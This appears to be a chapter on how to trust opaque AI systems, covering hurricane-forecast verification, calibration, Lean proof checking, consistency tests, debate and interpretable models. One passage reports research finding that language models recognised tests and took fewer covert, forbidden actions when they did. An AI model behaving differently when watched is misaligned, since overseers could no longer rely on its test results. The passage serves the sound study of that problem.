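Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the group with the network, and the rates of false alarms were almost the same. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but there were so few that chance could account for the difference (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%). The organisers had decided in advance that the network would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial supports the claim that screening with the network is not much worse and takes far less work. It does not establish that the network prevents interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths.

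The trial also tested only one system in one part of Sweden, with fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with other equipment would need its own evidence. It did not compare that system with an interpretable one. Hatherley and colleagues could still be right that an interpretable system would do better, but they would now have to show that it outperforms a method that has passed a trial.

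### Scoring a model against every storm

Hurricane forecasters can compare models without randomising, because every model can forecast the same storm and the predictions don't affect its course. The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and each year it compares them with the storms' actual tracks and strengths.

*WeatherNext* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. A physics model starts from current conditions and solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. DeepMind's model starts from the same conditions but applies relationships it has learned between variables such as pressure, wind and temperature. The model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts.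 The company previewed the model to a group of experts, including a hurricane specialist who had once suggested in a paper that forecasts of storm paths might be close to their limit. Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* reports that he called the model's performance potentially revolutionary.

Good results on past storms are weaker evidence than good results on storms that haven't happened yet. In the reviews Nature published of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, 2026), the paper on the model, one referee described independently evaluating its live forecasts. The referee considered this a much harder test and still found the model better than existing ones at predicting a storm's strength. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that the Center's staff also verified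 and tested AI tools before using any for operational decisions. They began doing so in late June 2025.

*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of that season. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles, between an Atlantic storm's position as predicted by each method and its actual position. The simple baseline uses only the storm's current motion and how past storms typically moved.

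| Forecast made | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| US global physics model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

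Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast up to three days ahead, although its three-day error was 18% smaller. The wording makes more sense in terms of skill, the measure they use in their charts:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

At three days, the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's had 77%. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind did even better at long range, with a four-day error of 56.7 nautical miles, compared with 77.8 for the official forecast.

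The model did less well on intensity, the speed of a storm's strongest sustained winds. In the Atlantic, its average error three days ahead was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's. Five days ahead, its average error was 21.9 knots, compared with 20.4 for the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, it was less accurate than the official forecast at every range. It still beat the US global physics model in both oceans at every range from half a day to five days.

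These comparisons leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's forecasts were not available early in the season. The official forecasters could also see the model's output for part of the year, so some of their accuracy may be due to it. Hogsett tells readers to rely on the official forecast because it surpasses any individual model, but for storm tracks in 2025 that was not true at most ranges. Consistency is a better reason to rely on it. Over 2023–25, the official track forecasts four and five days ahead changed less from one update to the next than those of the leading physics models. This matters because a town cannot order an evacuation and cancel it a few hours later.

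The model became famous for its forecast of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as one of that season's three Category 5 storms. Five days before landfall, the model predicted with high confidence that Melissa would strike Jamaica at that strength, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind AI Can Predict Hurricanes Days Earlier Than Current Systems*. Google DeepMind credits it with helping the Center issue an early warning. Hogsett agrees that the AI models were valuable very early on, but says that physics models did better on other storms and that the Center does not like to judge a tool by one success or failure. He is right about the statistics, because a model's average over a whole season is a much safer guide than a storm picked out afterwards, and people remember Melissa because the forecast was dramatic and correct.

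In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. Dan Brown, who runs the Center's forecasting operations, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that one reason to blend models is that individual ones can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Blending also works for the same reason as a vote of many cues, provided the models err in different ways. Hogsett expects AI and physics models to do so because they arrive at their forecasts so differently, though Brown points out that physics models helped produce the data on which the AI models trained.

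The Center published its 2025 figures at the end of March 2026, and the current season runs until the end of November. For now the best summary is *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* by the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), which reported on 10 September that DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones in both oceans. Lowry's data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center and a co-author of the Nature paper. The Atlantic lead was based on weak storms, since the first Atlantic hurricane of the year did not form until October.

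That hurricane was Isaias. Physics models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that it was Category 2 at landfall, but The Straits Times calls it a major storm, a term the Center uses only for Category 3 and above. The Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did. The results for this one storm followed the same pattern as the previous season's.

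Forecasters like the model but are uneasy about it. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," Lowry told KJZZ of such models, adding that the same goes for their mistakes. The model divides the world into 28-kilometre squares, but the winds near a storm's centre depend on much smaller processes. Even its developer, Google DeepMind, calls its accuracy at this resolution an open research question.

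The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its own AI model on a grid of about the same size as DeepMind's, but that model smooths out the strongest winds. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second learning system that corrects the model's errors. DeepMind's good record on intensity therefore applies to its own model, not to AI weather models in general. Because nobody fully understands why DeepMind's model succeeds, nobody can be sure which changes would make its intensity forecasts worse.

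### Whether a stated probability can be believed

An average error in miles measures how far off a forecast's single best guess tends to be. An official deciding whether to order an evacuation also wants to know how likely the disaster is, which requires a calibrated forecast.

The Center checks this for its own staff. Several times a day, forecasters use their judgement to give each patch of disturbed weather a probability, in steps of 10%, of becoming a tropical cyclone. Afterwards the Center counts how often cyclones formed at each stated probability. In 2025 forecasters made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic. Their two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, although cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated probability was 70% to 90%. Their seven-day forecasts of 10% to 30% were too low. The same check works on a neural network, because it doesn't require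 knowing how the forecaster or the network arrived at a probability.

Judging advice by its record requires many cases. If a system assigns a 70% chance of being right to each of ten predictions, about seven should be right, but a system with a true rate of 50% would also get seven or more right in 17% of sets of ten. Over 400 predictions, a system with a true rate of 70% would get about 280 right, typically varying by 9, while one with a true rate of 50% would get about 200 right.

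Calibration is also not enough by itself. If a river floods on one day in a thousand, a network that outputs 0.001 every day is perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting which days will flood. A network can also be calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups of days. Suppose it outputs 0.70 on 100 days, half with heavy rain and half with melting snow. If floods follow on 45 of the rainy days and 25 of the snowmelt days, the network looks calibrated because 70 of the 100 days had floods, but the chance was really 90% in rain and 50% in snowmelt. An evaluator can find this error by checking the two groups separately, but has to think of the division first.

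DeepMind's model expresses its uncertainty by producing many possible futures for each storm, 50 in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. During training, it makes two forecasts x1 and x2 of a quantity whose true value is y, and the loss is

½(|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|) − ½|x1 − x2|

Suppose a storm's winds reach 120 knots. Two forecasts of 100 give a loss of 20, while forecasts of 90 and 110 give a loss of 10, so the loss for a mistake is smaller when the forecasts show uncertainty. Spreading the forecasts as widely as possible would not help, because the network draws both at random and they may land far from the true speed on the same side. On average, the loss is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

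A referee of the Nature paper pointed to a weakness in this method. The loss scores each place and each variable separately, so the forecasts could be calibrated at every point and still be wrong about how places and variables vary together. For example, two towns may each face a 50% chance of hurricane winds because the storm will hit both or neither, or because it will hit exactly one. A region with one fleet of rescue boats would plan differently for the two cases. The referee asked for tests of these relationships and was satisfied that the revised paper mostly addressed the concerns.

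The Center uses its record in a simpler way to show the public how uncertain a forecast is. The cone on its maps consists of circles around the forecast positions, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle for the three-day forecast has a radius of 95 nautical miles. The cone can be drawn without explaining the forecast. But the circles are the same size for every storm in a season, so the cone doesn't show whether a particular storm is harder to predict than most.

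### How many cases make a record

Suppose a network has been right in all of its first ten cases. It might be nearly perfect, or it might be mediocre and lucky. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 26% and ten cases, that is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. A spotless record of ten is therefore just about believable for a system that errs a quarter of the time. Setting the probability equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

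upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases with no error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 cases without a mistake, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. A mistake raises the bound, so one error in 300 cases gives 1.6% instead of about 1%. The bound is what a cautious person can claim from the record alone. It is not an estimate of how often the system fails, and the true rate may be far lower.

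The record also has to include enough of the cases that matter. A flood network that has run for ten years has made about 3,650 daily forecasts. If the river flooded on three of those days, a network that never gave a warning would have been right 99.9% of the time. The town needs to know how often the network misses a flood, and it has only three floods to judge from. Even if the network caught all three, it could still miss up to 63% of floods. At three floods a decade, it would take a thousand years to test the network on 300.

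Similar cases provide less evidence than independent ones. The Atlantic figures for 2025 include 103 three-day forecasts, but these cover only about 11 storms because the Center issues a new forecast every six hours. If the forecasts for each storm were either all right or all wrong, a perfect season would leave an upper bound of 24% on the error rate, compared with 3% for 103 independent cases. Evaluators can get more cases by pooling, as the hurricane modellers do when they test on storms from several years and oceans. A town could also count floods on other rivers if it has some reason to think the network works the same way on them.

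### Where a record stops being a guide

Even a long record covers only particular conditions and a particular version of the system. Lowry told KJZZ that developers update AI weather models within months or even weeks, while physics models change once a year at best. Google DeepMind has since replaced the model it ran for most of the 2025 season with a later one, and by September 2026 it was showing forecasts from a third, experimental model. Its engineers can quickly test a new version on past storms, since one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute. But they know how those storms ended, and may have trained the new version on some of them. Storms are also changing, as a warmer climate makes them stronger and slower.

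A change for the worse can take a while to show. If a network's error rate rises from 1% to 10% after engineers build a dam upstream, it still has a 35% chance of getting the next ten cases right, and the chance of an unbroken run doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th case. A system that reads thousands of mammograms a month gets through 29 cases in hours, but that many floods take decades, so the town would do better to retest the network when the dam opens than to wait for mistakes.

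Some records lack the outcomes needed to judge advice. A judge who decides on bail releases some defendants and jails others until trial, and only those released can miss their court date. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the files. The judge releases the 60 who seem trustworthy in person, and 10% of them fail to appear. Of the 40 who are jailed, 40% would have failed to appear. Releasing all 100 would therefore have produced a rate of 22%, but the record shows only the 10%. A system trained and tested on that record would look accurate while underestimating the risk of releasing everyone.

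Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem in a 2018 study of about 760,000 defendants in New York City. Some judges are more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to them more or less by chance. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. They let an algorithm choose which of these people to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would, then compared the results with the strict judge's. The algorithm used decision trees, not a neural network. They estimated that it could cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates. The comparison cannot cover defendants whom every judge jails, because nobody has seen what they would do if released.

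Weather forecasting avoids most of this trouble. Evacuating a town doesn't change whether the river floods, so the town can check every forecast against what happened. But after an evacuation, the town can't observe how many people would have died had they stayed, so it can measure the accuracy of the network's forecasts much more easily than the value of acting on them.

The last difficulty is that a system may behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn similar behavior from training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that they were less likely to take covert, forbidden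 actions when they wrote this. Developers have since described the same awareness in newer models. A clean test result may therefore reflect the model's recognition of the test, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

A chatbot that advises officials might behave differently when it detects a test. Its record is more trustworthy when it comes from ordinary use, with people checking a random sample of answers that the model could not pick out in advance. This worry does not apply to DeepMind's hurricane model, which receives the same kind of atmospheric data in tests as in service, and training did not reward it for telling the two apart.

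## Checking an answer that has no record behind it

A network's track record helps only when similar questions keep coming up. If a town asks a network to design a new kind of bridge, or to predict whether a new tax would pay for a flood barrier, there are no earlier cases to score. This hardly matters for some questions, because people can check the answer itself without knowing how the network reached it.

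### Finding and checking

A person can find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn, which succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. As the numbers grow, finding the factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing equivalent to about 2,700 years on one processor core, but a laptop can multiply the factors together in a fraction of a second.

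Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that the product is 8,051, but it does not show that 83 is prime. If the network had answered that 8,051 cannot be factored, we could not have used this check, because there would have been no factors to multiply.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is the strongest case for trusting an answer of unknown origin, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. Human referees can take months to check a long proof and still miss a mistake. A proof checker such as Lean, which checked AlphaProof's work, is software that does this mechanically. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, a few basic axioms or theorems it has already checked. Writers can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", so readers also have to confirm that the proof doesn't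 rely on any such gaps or extra axioms. If it doesn't, the formal statement is proved, unless the checker is faulty.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a barrier will never be lower than the river. She measures in whole metres and writes that the barrier's height minus the river's level is never below zero. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. She therefore gets a valid proof even for a three-metre barrier and a five-metre river, although the river would overflow the barrier and flood the town.

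### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from one of its models. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs and that none of the proofs contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model produced them in an evaluation where it attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)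 reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the wrong sign, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had translated it faithfully.

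Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that checking those could take years, and that researchers had found nonsensical explanations, as well as results that other people had already proved. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

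Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Mathematicians can check a proof without them, but anyone deciding how far to trust the model's next unchecked proof needs them. Checking a proof also cannot confirm how the model produced it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

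### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

A month before the release, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model had found a case in which a solution breaks down. According to Mint, finding it took about 88 hours, and putting the proof into formal language and verifying it took another 17.

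The written proof and the Lean proof differed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how this can happen with an example from school algebra. They wrote a flawed proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write the argument in Lean. It produced a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was sound.

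In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so its bound is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not say it is wrong.

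Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, there is strong evidence that the equations can break down, but that evidence does not extend to the 166-page paper meant to explain why. Mathematicians who build on the lemma would be relying on a bound that Lean has not checked. So far, few have learned enough from the paper to build on anything in it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

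On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" in a rigorous sense. Under the official description of the prize problem, a weak kind of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the released Lean code proves only the weak kind. The post is polemical and gives only one side. But if its reading is right, the result falls short of what the problem requires, even if every step is valid. Only people who know the subject can settle what the formal statement means, by reading its definitions.

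OpenAI arranged this kind of reading for another result it announced that day, a disproof of a 1999 hypothesis about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It published the argument with a Lean version, and Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis, so they are well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches it.

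### Testing answers against each other

Most public questions have no formal statement. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed a test for answers that nobody can verify. The tester asks a system several related questions and checks whether its answers can all be true together.

Suppose a system gives a new policy a 70% chance of success and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of failure. If exactly one of these must happen, the two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. Someone who bet on both outcomes at these prices would pay €70 for a ticket worth €100 if the policy succeeds and €40 for one worth €100 if it fails. They would get back €100 either way and lose €10.

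So at least one figure is wrong, and we can tell without waiting to see how the policy turns out. The test does not show which figure is wrong. The true chance of success could be 70% or 60%, or it could be 5%, which would make both figures badly wrong.

Passing the test would prove much less. Systems that answer 70% and 30%, 5% and 95%, or 50% to everything all pass. The inconsistent system could also remove the contradiction without learning anything about the policy, by changing its answers from 70% and 40% to 65% and 35%. One way to score forecasts is to add up the squared errors. If the policy succeeds, the original figures score 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the corrected ones 0.245. If it fails, the scores are 0.85 and 0.845. The correction lowers the score by only 0.005 either way, while the difference between a good forecast and a bad one is more than a hundred times as large.

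Other tests use other logical relations. For example, the chance that a tax raises at least €20 million cannot be higher than the chance that it raises at least €10 million, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Fluri and colleagues found violations of such relations even in systems that perform very well. A chess program gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get worse in some years and better in others, although a record can only improve. A model deciding on bail granted it to one defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

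In 2024 Paleka and colleagues turned the betting argument into a score for forecasting systems, based on how much money a trader could make from their contradictions. Among the language models they tested, those with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately. The score can therefore help people choose between systems before the outcomes are known. It would be less useful if developers trained systems to do well on it, since a system can learn to avoid contradictions without learning more about the world.

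### Letting a second system criticise the first

A consistency test compares a system's answers with each other, so it will not expose a mistake that runs through all of them, but another system might. The mathematician who wrote about the 722 manuscripts asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". A bare verdict like this leaves readers with two systems that disagree and no way to choose between them. Bastounis and colleagues got a more useful answer when they told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes lemma. In under four minutes it identified the page of the paper and the lines of code where four derivatives had become five. They could confirm that it was right by looking at only those lines.

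Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on this difference. Two systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. In their first experiment, the judge was a small network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a dishonest one, who could both see the whole picture, took turns choosing the pixels.

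Experiments with people came next, mostly using long stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short written arguments for the right and wrong answers did not make judges more accurate. Longer exchanges worked better. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges who watched two people debate were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who talked to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

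That is a large gain, but the judges still chose the wrong answer about one time in eight. The set-up also favoured the truth, because the answer was in the story and a tool verified the debaters' quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more widely in 2024, with language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, logic and other tasks without a hidden text, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

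Two studies from 2025 examined conditions closer to those of public decisions. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already held strong views. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were between 4 and 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard one. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied oversight by a judge much weaker than the system it oversees. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 52% of the time if the gap in ability were as large as that between two chess players, the stronger of whom would win about ten games in eleven. At the same gap, the estimated success rate was between 9% and 14% in three other oversight games, including one about finding a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code.

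Long arguments can also mislead judges. Suppose a debater supports a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The judge has time to examine three. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but still has to guess which three steps the judge should examine, and will include the wrong one 3% of the time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it turned up in early trials with human debaters. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published rules of debate under which an honest debater can win without doing far more work than a dishonest one. Their proof assumes, roughly, that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is, and a long argument about a policy may well violate that assumption.

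### Where public questions fall

An engineering load calculation is close to the factoring example. Suppose a network designs a 10-metre bridge for the evacuation route, supported at both ends. An engineer can test the beam with a textbook formula, in which w is the load per metre and L is the length:

largest bending moment = wL²/8

With a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, this gives 20 × 100/8 = 250 kilonewton-metres. If the beam can withstand 400, it passes this check, and the engineer can run the other checks the same way without asking how the network chose the design. But she also has to choose the load. If lorries queue nose to tail during the evacuation and double the load, the moment is 500 and the bridge may fail. The formula does not show that 20 was the wrong figure, much as Lean reported no error in the statement about the barrier.

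Other questions allow less checking before anyone has to act.

| Question for the network | What people can check beforehand | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Will this beam carry the load? | The calculation | Whether the assumed load is right |
| Which buses should collect which residents? | That everyone has a seat and no bus is in two places at once | Whether a faster plan exists, and whether residents will turn up |
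| Will the river flood tonight? | The readings, and whether related forecasts agree | The answer, until morning |
| How will a new tax work? | The sums, and whether related forecasts agree | Most of the answer, perhaps permanently |

Suppose the network forecasts that a tax on paved land will raise €12 million a year without driving shops out of town. The treasurer can confirm that the amounts from each district add up to €12 million and that the forecast stays the same when she rewords the question. A second system might point out that the first one left out car parks, which she can check in the land register. But the forecast depends mostly on how owners will respond to a tax they have never paid, and there is no document with that answer for either system to quote. After a year the accounts will show the revenue, but not how many of the shops that closed would have closed without the tax.

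## Getting reasons out of an opaque system

The treasurer cannot check the tax forecast beforehand, but she could judge it better if she knew the reasons behind it. If it depends on the tax being small compared with shop rents, she can look up the rents. If it depends on records from towns whose shops had nowhere else to go, she can object that her town has a retail park just across the boundary. To get such reasons, engineers can build a model that people can read, compute an explanation of an opaque one, ask a language model to explain itself, or examine what happens inside a model.

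### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. It predicts an arrest for these people and no others:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
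- people with more than three earlier offences

A program found this list in records from Broward County, Florida. On those records it was about as accurate as the secret COMPAS formula, which takes more than 130 factors into account. The program looked for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least one case in a hundred to be worth adding. Gradient descent cannot do this search, because it changes numbers by small amounts and a rule is either on the list or not. The program instead used theorems to exclude most of the possible lists, and it finished in under a minute.

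Anyone reading the list can see that it leaves out how serious the current charge is, so a judge knows to consider that separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider it either, and many judges may not know this. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries at random, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance.

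Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, though many engineers assume it must be, at least where the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. By reading the models, the team found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

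More recent comparisons mostly find that readable models perform slightly worse than opaque ones or equally well. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report an average AUC of 0.917 for opaque models and 0.900 for a readable one, on tables of data about subjects such as diabetes, spam and wine. The opaque models therefore put 17 more pairs in the right order out of every 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case. The readable model has one curve for each input, and a person can add up the readings from the curves.

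The 0.917 figure is an average over four kinds of opaque model, only one of which is a neural network. An engineer would choose the best of the four for each task, which could widen the gap. A readable model with extra curves for pairs of inputs could narrow it.

For heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no gap between readable and opaque models. The readable model had an AUC of 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432, and the best opaque model 0.8440. Target leakage means that some inputs reveal the answer, which can make any kind of model look accurate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) found a larger gap for decisions about allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Readable rules settled 93.5% of the cases, but the average cost of the decisions was 9.1% higher than with an opaque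 model made of many decision trees.

AUC also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate. If a model halved every probability, its AUC would stay the same, because the order of the cases would not change. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One has an AUC of 0.73 but overstates risk by 15 percentage points, and the other has an AUC of 0.71 and accurate probabilities. Doctors and patients should prefer the second, since they act on the size of the risk.

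Rudin's case is therefore strong for tables of named measurements, which many courts and welfare offices use, but weaker for photographs and text. She argues that engineers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having the models compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. A person still has to judge why two patches count as similar. A simple form also doesn't guarantee a short reason, since the vote of 1,001 weak cues is a plain sum that nobody could keep entirely in mind.

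Readable models also take more work and expertise to build, and companies earn more from secret ones. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. She also proposes a milder rule, which would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. A town could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing a readable model.

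### Explaining one answer afterwards

If the town keeps its opaque network, a second program can compute an explanation of each answer. One of the most common methods, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among players who earned them together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the network's output as the winnings.

On the example day, the flood network's score was 0.2. To divide the credit between rainfall and river level, the program needs a baseline, which here is a day when both inputs are zero.

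| Inputs moved from zero to their values that day | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.7 |
| Rainfall (0.8) | −0.2 |
| River level (0.5) | −1.2 |
| Both | 0.2 |

If rainfall comes first, it raises the score from −0.7 to −0.2, a change of 0.5. If it comes after the river level, it raises the score from −1.2 to 0.2, a change of 1.4. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

rainfall = (0.5 + 1.4)/2 = 0.95

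river level = (−0.5 + 0.4)/2 = −0.05

The two values add up to 0.90, the difference between the day's score and the baseline's. This equality holds for any number of inputs. With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations to run, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The river level lowers the score by 0.5 when there is no rain and raises it by 0.4 when there is. These effects average to −0.05, so an official who saw only that value would conclude that the river hardly mattered. The negative effect is the fault that makes the network rate a full river as safe when there is no rain. Separately, rainfall adds 0.5 and the river subtracts 0.5, so the whole rise of 0.90 comes from the two together. The method splits this joint effect equally, adding 0.45 to each input's separate effect, which gives the values above.

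The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a damp day with rainfall of 0.6 and a river level of 0.2, rainfall gets 0.35 and the river gets 0.15, so the river now counts in favour of a flood. A third method uses slopes, as training does, but with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. On the example day, the slope of the score is 3 for rainfall and 1 for river level, so a slightly higher river would have raised the score. The figure for the river is −0.05, 0.15 or 1, depending on the question. All three are correct, but an official who receives only one may not know which question it answers.

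Rudin objects more generally that such explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the network could replace it. The Shapley values above add up for one day, but nobody can use them to work out what the network would output on another.

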